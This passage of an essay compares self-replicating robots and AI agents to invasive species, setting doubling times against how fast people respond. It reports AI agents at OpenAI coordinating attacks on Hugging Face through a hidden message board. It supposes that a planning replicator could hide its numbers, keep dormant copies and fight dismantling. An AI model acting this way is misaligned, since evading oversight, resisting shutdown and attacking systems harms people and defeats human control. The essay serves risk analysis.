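The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. When f is 0.1 percent, this is about ten.

| Doubling time | Noticed at 10% | Noticed at 0.1% | Noticed at one millionth |
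|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes (bacteria) | 1.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 6 weeks (rats in good conditions) | 5 months | 14 months | 2.3 years |
| 1 year (robots at first, by Forethought's estimate) | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Better detection helps less than slower growth does. Noticing the population when it is a thousand times smaller adds ten doublings of warning, which is ten years for the robots but little more than three hours for the bacteria.

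People have responded to real outbreaks at very different speeds. Treating Darwin's marina took nine days, and the first COVID-19 vaccine reached the public in 333 days. The new screwworm plant in Texas may not reach full output until two and a half years after the first US case of the outbreak. In the Mediterranean, nobody acted on scientists' call to eradicate the seaweed *Caulerpa*.

None of these responses would be fast enough to stop something that doubled every 20 minutes. If machines doubled every six weeks, a response as fast as the COVID-19 vaccine would come after about eight doublings, so a population noticed at 0.1 percent of its final size would already have reached about a quarter of it. If they doubled once a year, the population would not yet have doubled when that response came, and even the Texas plant's schedule would be fast enough.

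However, robots could do decisive harm long before their population reaches its final size. Even 0.1% of 100 trillion robots is 100 billion, or about 12 for each person. The time 100,000 robots would take to become as numerous as people may be a more useful measure than the final size. That growth requires about 16 doublings, which would take 16 years at one doubling a year and less than two years at one every six weeks. If the rate started at one doubling a year and itself doubled after every three doublings, the middle of the range that Forethought considers likely, it would take about six years.

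Several things favour the defenders at this stage. Forethought notes that the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and that a new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Doubling in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Steelworks and power stations are also hard to hide. But defenders would find it difficult to decide when ordinary industrial growth had become dangerous, since until then it would look like prosperity and many people would be profiting from it.

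Software could leave much less time to respond. Forethought points out that a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, while millions of robots would take years to build. People would therefore need to agree in advance on what should trigger a response. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable way to tell when a group of AI agents has become able to evolve. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive three possible warning signs from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

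### When the replicator can plan

AI is now often compared to invasive species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AIs could outcompete humans as invasive species outcompete native ones, and adds that humans' only advantage is moving first. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks contrasts this view with the more familiar fear that one AI will escape and suddenly kill everyone. He expects many AI agents, with the most influence going to those that spread best, and worries that humans will become a "second-class species". That loss would be gradual, and there might be no single moment when people clearly had to act.

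Perrigo made the comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026), after AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they shared weaknesses they had found and coordinated the attacks in a way that rabbits and algae can't.

The comparison may therefore be too reassuring. Most of the populations in the table could not plan ahead, and several checks worked only for that reason. The reindeer could not ration their lichen or store any for a bad winter. A replicator that could plan might stop growing before it outgrew its food supply, or replace a scarce material, as humans did with nitrogen fertilizer. It might also keep its numbers too low to attract attention, or leave inactive copies to restart growth after an eradication campaign ended. If people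 tried to dismantle it, it could fight back. Its planning would protect what it needed, which might not include the clean air or farmland that people need.

But planning doesn't remove the need for physical supplies. A robot industry would need mines, refineries and chip factories as well as robots, and it would depend on people until it could replace all of them. One Dutch company, ASML, currently makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. If people withheld such equipment early on, the industry could keep using its existing chips but could not make more. People would lose this advantage once the machines had built their own supply chain. A microscopic replicator would not need a supply chain, but it would be much harder to design. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, says it would have to fit a way to move, a protective shell, a full set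 of instructions, a means of digesting raw materials and the tools to build with them into one tiny package. The center concludes that nobody would make one by accident.

Unlike an ecosystem, the defenders can plan too. Myxoma virus could multiply only after it reached the rabbits, but people can design and stockpile a countermeasure before they need it, as Freitas's defenders would have to. They can also share the work between countries, as they did against smallpox. Freitas and Merkle argue that a ban on all research into self-copying machines would mainly hold back responsible groups, who would otherwise develop the defences. They favour banning only the dangerous designs.

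Much would depend on whether the defenders could trust their own AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich compare today's AI to domesticated animals, because companies select it for obedience. They accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Müller and his co-authors reply that animal breeders select mostly for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. They say companies, however, select AI for intelligence, which may affect control. Boudry answers that chess programs have, over decades, become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are weak evidence because they only choose moves in a game, while AI agents can run other programs and break into computers.
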